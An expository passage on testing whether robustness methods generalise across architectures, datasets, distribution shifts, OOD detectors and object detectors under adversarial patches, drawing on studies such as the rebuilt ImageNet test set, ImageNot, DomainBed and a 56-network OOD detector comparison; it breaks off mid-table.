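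*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sound design to test a defence. It adds one component to existing adversarial training on four models from different families. Each defended model starts from the same weights as its baseline and differs only in how training combines the losses on attacked examples. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the design tests whether the gain holds across families but not across sizes. A defence's effect can also differ between models of the same size. Provisional results in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) suggest that paraphrasing prompts may have made one of two models easier to attack.

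### Choosing a small panel

A panel for testing a defence should include at least two families and at least two sizes of each. For the team, this could mean a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, a small vision transformer and a larger one. Suppose the gains are as follows:

| | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Transformer | +0.2 | −0.3 |

Moving to the larger network lowers the gain by 0.5 points in both families, and moving to a transformer lowers it by 1.8 points at both sizes. If the team had tested only the ResNet-18 and the larger transformer, it would have seen the gain fall from 2.0 to −0.3 without knowing whether family or size was mainly responsible. If the explanation for why the method works involves a particular component, such as batch normalisation, the panel should also include a network without it.

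High scores on ImageNet are a poor guide to which networks belong in the panel. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) trained 500 convolutional networks on each of nine datasets. On some datasets, including one of power line photographs, the networks that did best on ImageNet tended to do worse. The study measured only clean accuracy, but a panel of networks chosen for their ImageNet scores could be unrepresentative for robustness too. It makes more sense to pick networks that people use for the kind of data in the claim.

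Each network also has to train properly without the defence. Singh and colleagues note that some modern architectures hardly work on CIFAR-10. If a transformer barely learns the task without the defence, the lack of a gain is only weak evidence against the defence. The team should first find a recipe that trains the baseline properly, and should report any network that trains without the defence but fails to train with it.

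Researchers have to retune both the baseline and the defence on every network, giving each the same number of trials and the same starting weights. If the defence has an extra setting, such as AWP's γ, they have to tune it within that same number of trials. Retuning only the defence would bring back false gains on every network from unequal settings.

Running the defence once on each new network with its original settings also helps, because it shows what users will get if they copy the published configuration. The retuned result shows what the method can do on that network. If the gain appears only after retuning, the defence may still be useful, but anyone who adopts it has to allow time and compute for the search.

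## Repeating the test on other datasets and kinds of shift

Even if a defence works on several networks, its gain may still depend on the dataset. CIFAR-10 has tiny photographs, ten easily distinguished classes and 5,000 training images per class, and another dataset may differ in all of these respects. The team can check this with two tests, and a defence can pass one and fail the other. The first keeps the trained networks and changes only the test images, which shows how those networks handle a distribution shift. The second retrains both networks on a new dataset, which shows whether the training method works there too.

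### What changes with the dataset

Under a per-pixel limit, an attacker can alter every pixel, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 × 224 has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 photograph. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, shows why this matters. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by

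ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The sum can grow with the number of pixels, so a budget that is mild on small images may be severe on large ones. Some critics doubt that CIFAR-10 results carry over to higher resolutions at all.

A dataset with more classes gives an attacker more wrong labels to aim for, and some of them may be very close to the right one. ImageNet, for example, has 147 categories of dog (Salaudeen and Hardt, *ImageNot*, 2024). Fewer images per class make overfitting more likely, which should favour a method such as AWP that works by reducing it. Label quality also differs between datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. A method that makes a network fit its training labels more closely will also make it fit the doubtful ones more closely.

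Datasets also contain different shortcuts, or spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example in which most photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, so a model may label any animal on grass a cow. A method that stops a network from using the background will probably lower accuracy where the shortcut works and raise it where the shortcut fails, so it can improve results on one dataset and worsen them on another.

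Moving to another dataset can change the scores, the size of the gain and the ranking of methods, and any of these can change without the others. Suppose the baseline scores 50% on CIFAR-10, defence A 52% and defence B 51%, while on a harder dataset the baseline scores 30%, A 31% and B 32%. All the scores have fallen, A's gain over the baseline has halved, and B has overtaken A. The results still support the claim that A improves robustness, but not that it is the best defence.

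### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested a very mild change in data. They made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs from about the same period as the originals and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed each class. They ran existing networks on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

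Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet results show that the ranking hardly changed.

| Network | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

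ResNet-152's lead over AlexNet grew slightly, from 21.8 to 23.0 points, while PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared. Across all the networks, the results followed a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted networks to the old test images, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, and the slopes would be below 1. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to the images, although they can't rule out overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount.

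They also showed how sensitive the scores are to the choice of images. For each candidate photograph, they recorded the share of crowd workers who selected it as an example of its class, then built three test sets with different average shares. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set with an average share of 93%, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 11.8 points lower at 73%. All three sets had correct labels. The 14-point difference between the first and last sets was as large as the range of accuracy among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

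In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt later recreated ImageNet by choosing images from their captions alone, and networks trained on ImageNet again did much worse on the new images. Shirali and Hardt argue that people favour stereotypical examples when they choose photographs by looking at them.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the results fall on a line, though not as the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty t and every network a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

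accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying Φ⁻¹ to a network's accuracy gives a linear function of its skill, so if networks are plotted by their transformed accuracies on any two test sets, the points lie on a straight line.

The model gives a rough way to compare gains from different baselines. Under PGD, the A3 module added 3.51 points to a 51.59% baseline on CIFAR-10 and 2.17 points to a 27.44% baseline on CIFAR-100. The same improvement on the Φ⁻¹ scale would have added about 3.0 points on CIFAR-100. The lower baseline can therefore explain about 0.5 points of the 1.3-point difference. The rest may come from the dataset itself or from chance.

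One of the CIFAR-10 networks was adversarially trained. Its result fell almost exactly on the same line as the others, so its robustness to attacks gave it no visible advantage on new photographs.

### ImageNot

The rebuilt test sets kept the original classes, image sources and labelling procedures, and Recht and colleagues did not train the networks on new data. Salaudeen and Hardt changed all of these things. Their dataset, ImageNot, matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but uses different classes. The images come from a collection of 5.8 billion captioned web images. Salaudeen and Hardt selected them by using a language model to compare the captions with dictionary definitions of the classes. No person checked the labels, which contain far more errors than ImageNet's. The two datasets look different enough that a classifier could tell which one an image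 came from 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, including AlexNet, a ResNet, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt. Because they knew how these ranked on ImageNet, they might have unconsciously kept tuning until the same order appeared. They guarded against this by giving every architecture the same number of tuning runs, fixed in advance, and widening the search only if a network failed to train.

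The nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best network's lead over AlexNet shrank from 28 points to about 20. But on both datasets the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided every accuracy by AlexNet's, these ratios had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01 between the two datasets. Whether an improvement stays the same size on a new dataset can therefore depend on whether one measures it in points or as a ratio.

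This is strong evidence that large advances in architecture don't depend on ImageNet's particular classes or clean labels. It is weaker evidence about changes in the number of classes or images, since ImageNot kept both fixed. Salaudeen and Hardt note that on some smaller and older datasets, Kornblith and colleagues (2019) found a less exact match in rankings, though the correlation was still strong. Tuggener and colleagues found datasets on which the best ImageNet networks tended to do worse. For models that link images with text, *LOVM* (2023) found that ranking by ImageNet accuracy misses changes in order between datasets.

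### Do gains under artificial damage reach natural shifts?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 with ordinary training and 86 with a robustness method, such as adversarial training or special augmentation. The conditions included image corruptions, PGD attacks and seven natural shifts, among them the rebuilt ImageNet test set and neighbouring frames of the same video.

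A method can raise accuracy on shifted images just by making the network a better classifier. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the line predicts 64.2% for a network with an original accuracy of 76%, and 66.4% for one with 78%. If a method moves a network from the first pair of scores to the second, it has gained 2.2 points on the new images, but any other way of adding two points to ordinary accuracy would probably have done the same. Taori and colleagues separate out this effect with a measure they call effective robustness:

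effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on standard images)

Here β gives the accuracy on shifted images expected of an ordinarily trained network with the same standard accuracy. In the example, effective robustness is zero both with and without the method. They also report relative robustness, the accuracy on shifted images with the method minus the accuracy without it, which is the same as the gain.

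A useful method needs to score above zero on both measures. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the video tests, but for ResNet-50 models the average gain was −8.5 points. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than expected between neighbouring frames, but were so much less accurate to begin with that an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the hardest frames.

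Robustness to artificial damage poorly predicted robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Among networks with robustness methods or extra training data, effective robustness on that set correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. These are averages over many kinds of damage, and a specific kind may still predict a specific shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a gain of 5.7. Adversarial training can therefore help with some natural shifts, even though it did not help on the new Flickr photographs.

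Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and not reliably. The best network trained this way reduced the accuracy drop on the rebuilt test set from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23. When Taori and colleagues trained on smaller parts of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images per class, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change. This suggests that adding more images isn't enough to improve effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

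Web-scale training data has since made such results harder to interpret. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that these datasets cover so many kinds of image that they may include the test domains. For example, sketches don't test generalisation to a new domain if the network saw thousands of them in training.

### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

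Domain generalisation methods train a network on data from several sources, or domains, to make it work on a new one. For example, a network might learn to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, just pools the data and minimises the average error.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses a test suite called DomainBed to compare ordinary training with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, gave every algorithm 20 random choices of settings, and repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

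Their ordinary training beat the best published specialised results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on all four datasets for which they give a direct comparison. They credit a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and on one dataset more training data. When they trained the specialised algorithms under the same conditions, none beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of three rules for choosing settings. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.2%.

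The averages hide some larger differences. The table gives the gain over ordinary training, in points, for three of the algorithms on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | CORAL | Mixup | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS (photographs from four older datasets) | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | +0.3 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | +1.1 | +1.5 | −2.1 |
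| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | −0.8 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| DomainNet (six styles, many classes) | +0.6 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

Mixup gains only 0.1 points on average over all seven datasets, but each of its gains and losses on the last four datasets here is about twice its standard error or more. A paper that tested Mixup only on Office-Home and Terra Incognita could have reported a consistent improvement.

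Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that specialised algorithms can never win, and later critics have questioned their test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that networks pre-trained on ImageNet may already have information about the test domain. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues question whether the much higher scores of newer methods come from the methods or from better pre-training. Comparing a method with ordinary training from the same pre-trained weights rules out better pre-training as the explanation for a gain.

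A method can also look better on artificial datasets than on real ones. *Understanding Domain Generalization* found that wrong labels make ordinary training rely more on shortcuts, and that specialised algorithms resist this in synthetic experiments. On real datasets, this resistance did not necessarily make them more accurate than ordinary training.

### Why rankings of architectures hold when small gains do not

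The ImageNot and DomainBed results can be reconciled, because the same variation between datasets can reorder methods with similar scores without reordering widely separated ones. The architectures on ImageNot spanned 28 points, whereas the nine DomainBed averages ran from 65.5% to 67.2%. Suppose the difference between two methods follows a normal distribution across datasets, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 28-point average lead would practically never reverse, but a 2-point lead would reverse on about 16% of datasets and a 0.2-point lead on about 46%.

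The comparisons also concern different properties. Better architectures usually have higher ordinary accuracy, which largely determined shifted accuracy on the shifts that Taori and colleagues studied. A robustness method is supposed to raise shifted accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, and it may lower ordinary accuracy, as adversarial training usually does. Robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* lost 4.8 to 7.8 points of clean accuracy. With a slope of 1.69, that loss would lower their accuracy on the rebuilt test set by roughly 8 to 13 points, unless the training also protected against the shift. The one adversarially trained network that Recht and colleagues tested showed no such protection.

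### Accuracy on the line, and what it can hide

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong linear correlations between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on shifted data for a wide range of models and shifts, including variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and a satellite-image task. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that when this pattern holds, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows a similar line, so researchers can estimate accuracy on new images without labels.

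It is also puzzling, because a network that gets better at using a shortcut should do worse once the shortcut fails. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks show the pattern because the shortcuts still work after the shift. Such benchmarks are misspecified for testing whether a method reduces reliance on shortcuts.

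Chest drains have misled classifiers of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). In an invented example, of 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 90 already have a drain, while 100 healthy people have none. A "drain classifier" diagnoses a collapsed lung whenever it detects a drain. An "anatomy classifier" uses only the appearance of the lungs and is right 85% of the time.

| Test images | Drain classifier | Anatomy classifier |
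|---|---|---|
| The training hospital | 95% | 85% |
| A second hospital with the same practice | 95% | 85% |
| Patients who have not yet had treatment | 50% | 85% |

A method that turned the first classifier into the second would appear to lose 10 points at both hospitals. Its 35-point gain would show up only in results for untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most. Moving to the second hospital is a real distribution shift, but it cannot test whether a classifier relies on the drain.

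Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a related account, in which the shortcut's link with the label must reverse or become much weaker in the test data. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, including, according to Stanford HAI, many image datasets from the DomainBed and WILDS suites. Events that change the world abruptly, such as a pandemic, are among the more promising sources of test data.

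DomainBed includes an artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training, but the relationship flips in the test data. An algorithm called IRM looks for features whose relationship with the label stays the same across domains. It beat ordinary training by 11.7 points when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on test-domain images, but was 0.2 points worse when they chose settings on training-domain images, where colour still helped. So even a test with a well-designed shift may miss a gain if researchers choose settings on data where the shortcut works. Choosing them on the test domain isn't a fair solution, because a real user wouldn't have those labels.

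A strong line is therefore a reason for caution about claims involving shortcuts, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Benchmarks with a strong line can still be useful. For example, the rebuilt ImageNet test set is a good test of whether a method helps on new photographs from the same source.

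The pattern can also hold across a whole benchmark but reverse in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of images on which more accurate networks did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that models that were better at diagnosing chest X-rays overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. A search for reversals will find some by chance or because of bad labels, so the recognisable medical groups are more convincing evidence than the share of the test set affected. Salaudeen and colleagues also excluded the images that were misclassified most often, which might simply be hard.

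### When the shift gets slightly stronger

A gain measured at one strength of shift may not hold at another. DomainBed's report gives an example using Rotated MNIST, in which each domain contains handwritten digits rotated by a different angle and a network has to classify digits at an angle it did not train on. The table compares ordinary training with the published results of a specialised method by Ilse and colleagues (2019).

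| Held-out angle | Specialised method | Ordinary training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 99.1% | 98.9% | +0.2 |
| 45° | 99.2% | 99.1% | +0.1 |
| 60° | 99.3% | 99.0% | +0.3 |
| 75° | 93.0% | 96.7% | −3.7 |

The method does slightly better than ordinary training when the held-out angle is 60°, but clearly worse when it is 75°. At 60°, the network can interpolate, because the training data include digits at 45° and 75°. At 75°, it has to go beyond every angle it has seen. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ordinary training used many more different digits, which may explain why it did better at 75°. Even so, testing only the middle angles would not have revealed the reversal.

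When a gain changes between datasets, part of the change comes from the difference in baseline accuracy. In the difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, an improvement that adds 2 points to a 50% baseline adds only about 0.9 points to a 10% baseline. The effect is more extreme on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, regardless of their ImageNet accuracy. Among more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. A gain of zero means little if the baseline is also near chance, so the team needs to test at shift strengths where the baseline still classifies a fair share of the images correctly.

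### Choosing datasets that could refute the claim

A new dataset is most informative if the team can say beforehand what result would count against its claim.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gain does not depend on the number of classes | Train on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10 cut to 500 images per class | The gain is much smaller on CIFAR-100 only |
| The defence helps on newly collected photographs | Test the trained networks on a rebuilt test set | No gain |
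| The defence does more than improve ordinary accuracy | Compare it with ordinary networks of similar accuracy on the same shift | Its result falls on their line |
| The defence reduces reliance on a shortcut | Test on images where the shortcut is absent or reversed | Ordinary training does equally well |
| The gain holds as the shift gets stronger | Test at several neighbouring strengths | The gain vanishes or reverses from one level to the next |

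The first row uses a reduced CIFAR-10 because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes but only a tenth as many training images in each. If the gain shrinks as much on the reduced CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, the cause is probably the smaller number of images per class. The team could also lower the resolution of a larger dataset or deliberately add wrong labels, changing one property at a time.

Testing on more datasets may add little if they all have the same kind of shift. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, as when the test images have a style absent from training, from correlation shift, as when the relationship between colour and label reverses. Testing on four datasets of new artistic styles would cover only diversity shift.

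Small test sets limit what the team can conclude. The standard error from the choice of test images was about 0.3 points for the team's original pair of networks. It would rise to about 0.7 on the 2,000 rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, so a gain of 0.5 on those images would be compatible with both no effect and most of the original gain.

The team also has to check that no pre-training data comes from the test domain, and should choose the datasets and the rule for selecting settings before seeing results. It has to retune the baseline as carefully as the defence, just as it does on a new architecture.

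## Repeating the test with other detectors

Some robustness claims depend on a detector as well as a network and a dataset. Suppose the team with the 2-point gain also reports that its defended network makes unfamiliar images easier to flag, but has tried only one out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Another detector might show no improvement, or a loss. The same problem arises when a defence has protected only one object detector, or when a lie detector for language models has caught only one kind of lie.

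### How three types of OOD detector work

Many OOD detectors are post-hoc, meaning they can be added to a finished network without retraining it. They use numbers that the network already computes. For each image, the second-to-last layer outputs a long list of numbers called features or activations. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

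An output-layer detector uses only the network's final output. The simplest one, maximum softmax probability (MSP), measures how familiar an input is by the probability of its top class. If that probability is 97% for a terrier and 41% for an unknown machine, a threshold of 60% separates them. MSP fails when the network gives a high top-class probability to a kind of object that was not in its training data.

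A feature-distance detector compares an image's features with those of the training images. One version, KNN, uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image:

S(x) = −‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖

Here h(x) is the image's list of features, and h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th most similar list from the training set. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a more familiar image, as with MSP.

Activation clipping relies on a pattern in ordinarily trained networks. Familiar images tend to produce fairly even activations, while unfamiliar ones produce activations that are lower on average but more variable. ReAct, the best-known clipping detector, caps every activation at a limit, for example the value that 90% of training activations stay below. It then recomputes the class scores z₁ to z_K from the capped activations and combines them into an energy score:

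S(x) = log(exp z₁ + exp z₂ + … + exp z_K)

A class whose score is the sum of three activations shows why capping can help. A familiar image with activations of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 scores 3.0. An unfamiliar image with activations of 0.2, 0.1 and 3.2 scores 3.5, so it wrongly appears more familiar. Capping each activation at 1.2 leaves the familiar image's score at 3.0 and lowers the unfamiliar image's score to 1.5.

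### 21 OOD detectors on 56 versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks. All were ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, so apart from random variation they differed only in their training recipe. One used the original recipe, and most of the others used adversarial training, augmentation, self-supervised or contrastive learning, or a modern recipe that combines many improvements.

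The unfamiliar images came from eight test sets in four categories. Near images show objects that resemble ImageNet's classes, and far images include textures and unfamiliar plants and animals. Extreme images are handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Synthetic images are artificial and probe specific weaknesses, such as sensor failures. Krumpl and colleagues ran the tests with OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection. They also retuned the detectors' settings for each network, so old settings alone don't explain a bad result on a modern network.

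Researchers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier will also be better at OOD detection. The table gives the FPR95 (lower is better) of six of the networks, averaged over all detectors and test sets.

| Training recipe | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, largest per-pixel budget | 54.6% | 73.2% |
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 42.1% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen distortions) | 77.5% | 40.2% |
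| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 58.9% |
| timm C2 (modern combined recipe) | 80.0% | 47.5% |
| TorchVision 2 (modern combined recipe) | 80.9% | 62.9% |

Up to the accuracy of the original recipe, more accurate networks tended to be better at OOD detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. This weak correlation does not mean that accuracy itself harms detection. AutoAugment improved both, and the two modern recipes in the table differ by less than a point in accuracy but by 15 points in FPR95.

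Krumpl and colleagues then split the variance of AUROC over all combinations of network, detector and image category into its sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Category of unfamiliar image | 34.22% |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| Interaction of all three | 8.66% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Interaction of detector and category | 5.30% |
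| Interaction of network and category | 3.39% |
| Residual | 10.62% |

The interaction of network and detector explains more than either does alone. The largest share, 34.22%, arises because some categories are harder for nearly every detector. That difficulty cancels out in a comparison of two detectors on the same images, so only the terms that involve the detector affect which one is better.

The three-way term is mostly noise. Its F-ratio, which would be about 1 if there were no effect, is 1.16. Without it, the terms involving the detector account for 33.4% of the variance. A detector's average advantage makes up about a fifth of that, and its match with the network makes up nearly two-thirds. A ranking of detectors on a single network therefore mostly shows which ones suit that network.

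These shares depend on the test images. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near category, on which most detectors struggle, the share of variance from the interaction between network and detector rose to about a third. It fell to 16.5% when they left out the far category. The spread between networks was often widest on the extreme and synthetic images, although these look easiest. A team that tested only on near images could therefore wrongly conclude that its detector is insensitive to the training recipe.

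### Why detectors tuned to ordinary training lose most

ReAct shows how large the effect of the recipe can be. The table compares its FPR95 with that of a simple detector that uses the highest class score before softmax. The gain is how much lower FPR95 is with ReAct.

| Training recipe | Highest class score | ReAct | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 30.6% | 16.8% | +13.9 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 57.7% | 40.5% | +17.2 |
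| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% | +12.4 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% | −11.0 |

On the first three networks, ReAct is clearly better than the simple score. On the fourth, the most accurate of the four, it is 11 points worse and not far from the 95% that random scoring would give. Testing ReAct only on the original network, even with many training runs, would not have revealed this reversal.

The cause is a change in the features. MixUp and CutMix compress them into a smaller range. TorchVision 2, which combines both with several other regularisation methods, compresses them much further and increases the share of activations close to zero more than a hundredfold. ReAct depends on the difference in activation patterns between familiar and unfamiliar images, which changes with the features. ReAct and two other detectors that modify activations, ASH and SCALE, did best or nearly best on the original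 network, probably because researchers developed and tested them on similar networks.

Detectors that depend less on the size of individual activations performed more consistently across networks. GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers of the network, lost 1.7 points of AUROC on average when Krumpl and colleagues moved it from the original network to the others. SCALE had the best average rank over all 56 networks even though its performance varied widely between them, so it can still be the right choice for someone who has checked it on their own network.

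Another weakness of output-layer detectors is that they respond to difficult images as well as unfamiliar ones. MSP had an AUROC of 90.7% when the network classified the familiar images correctly, but 67.7% when it misclassified them. GRAM's AUROC was 89.7% in both cases. If a new training method makes a network more confident about difficult images, MSP may therefore show a gain in OOD detection even if the features of unfamiliar images are no easier to tell apart from those of familiar ones. Adding a detector such as GRAM would help to expose this problem of construct validity.

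Krumpl and colleagues also tried four vision transformers. Again, detectors based on distances or feature statistics performed fairly well, and those that modify activations did much worse. Four networks are too few to measure how strongly detector performance on transformers depends on the recipe, or to tell whether architecture matters more.

### Predicting which OOD detector will suit a network

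In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested 22 detectors on both convolutional VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, with four training datasets of small images. They used CLIP's features to measure how far each set of unfamiliar images was from the training data, then sorted the sets into near, middle and far groups.

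On VGG-13, output-layer scores did best on near images, while detectors that use distances and angles between features became more competitive on middle and far ones. On the vision transformers, the best detectors were often those that reconstruct an image's features from the main directions in which the training features vary and use a large reconstruction error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

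A detector can also fail on a new dataset for a reason that is easy to fix, so early failures might lead someone to give up on an approach too soon. Mahalanobis distance, a feature-distance score that accounts for how widely the training features spread in each direction, worked well on CIFAR-sized problems but at first seemed unstable on ImageNet. Researchers later found that normalising the features solved much of the problem. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested ImageNet networks, the normalised version was the best detector in 34% of cases and the original in 6%.

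If the best detector depends on a network's features, measuring those features might help in choosing a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. In neural collapse, the features of each class gather tightly around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights line up with those averages. The VGG-13 networks were close to full collapse, while the vision transformers were far from it. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors.

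Their prediction method has four steps:

1. On the VGG-13 networks, use rank tests to find the group of detectors that are statistically tied for best in each condition.
2. For each detector, fit a formula that estimates from the eight measurements how likely it is to belong to the best group.
3. Take the same measurements on a new network, here a ResNet-18, without showing it any unfamiliar images.
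4. Shortlist every detector with an estimated chance of at least 50%. This gave about 8 of the 22.

They judged the shortlists by regret, which is how much worse the result is than it would have been with the best possible choice:

regret = (lowest error among the shortlisted detectors) − (lowest error among all 22)

The error is AUGRC, the risk that the system accepts an input it should have rejected, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose the best of the 22 detectors has an error of 40.0, the best on the shortlist 40.9, and a detector used out of habit 42.1. The shortlist then has a regret of 0.9 and the habitual choice a regret of 2.1. A regret of zero would mean that the shortlist contains the best detector, but not that the detectors on it are good.

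| Unfamiliar images | Best fixed detector | Random shortlist of the same size | Predicted shortlist | Reduction against the fixed detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 55% |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 | 75% |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 | 80% |

The reductions of 55% to 80% come from comparing the best of about eight detectors with a single fixed one. A random shortlist of the same size already removes between 30% and 61% of the fixed detector's regret. Compared with random shortlists, the predicted shortlist reduces regret by about 36% on near and middle images and 65% on far ones. The calculation also assumes that the user picks the best detector from the shortlist.

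The prediction worked only between closely related convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. So the measurements can help narrow the choice for a network similar to ones already studied, but they can't replace a test on an unfamiliar architecture.

### Patch defences on 11 object detectors

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that makes an object detector miss an object, such as a pedestrian, or report one that isn't there. Most defences try to find the patch and remove it from the image before the detector runs. Here the method being tested is the defence, with the detector as part of the test setting.

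Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, re-evaluated 11 defences using 11 object detectors and 13 attacks. Earlier papers had used different patches, positions and settings, which made their results hard to compare. Their new test set has 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. They tested nine of the defences on all 11 detectors. The other two, which they tested on only two detectors, are certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee for patches of limited size and number.

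The main score is average precision (AP) for people, which combines the share of people the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The table gives the mean AP under attacks meant to hide people, for six of the object detectors and four of the defences.

| Object detector | No defence | NutNet | PAD | NAPGuard | DIFFender |
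|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDETR | 4.6 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 36.8 |
| CenterNet | 14.7 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 38.4 |
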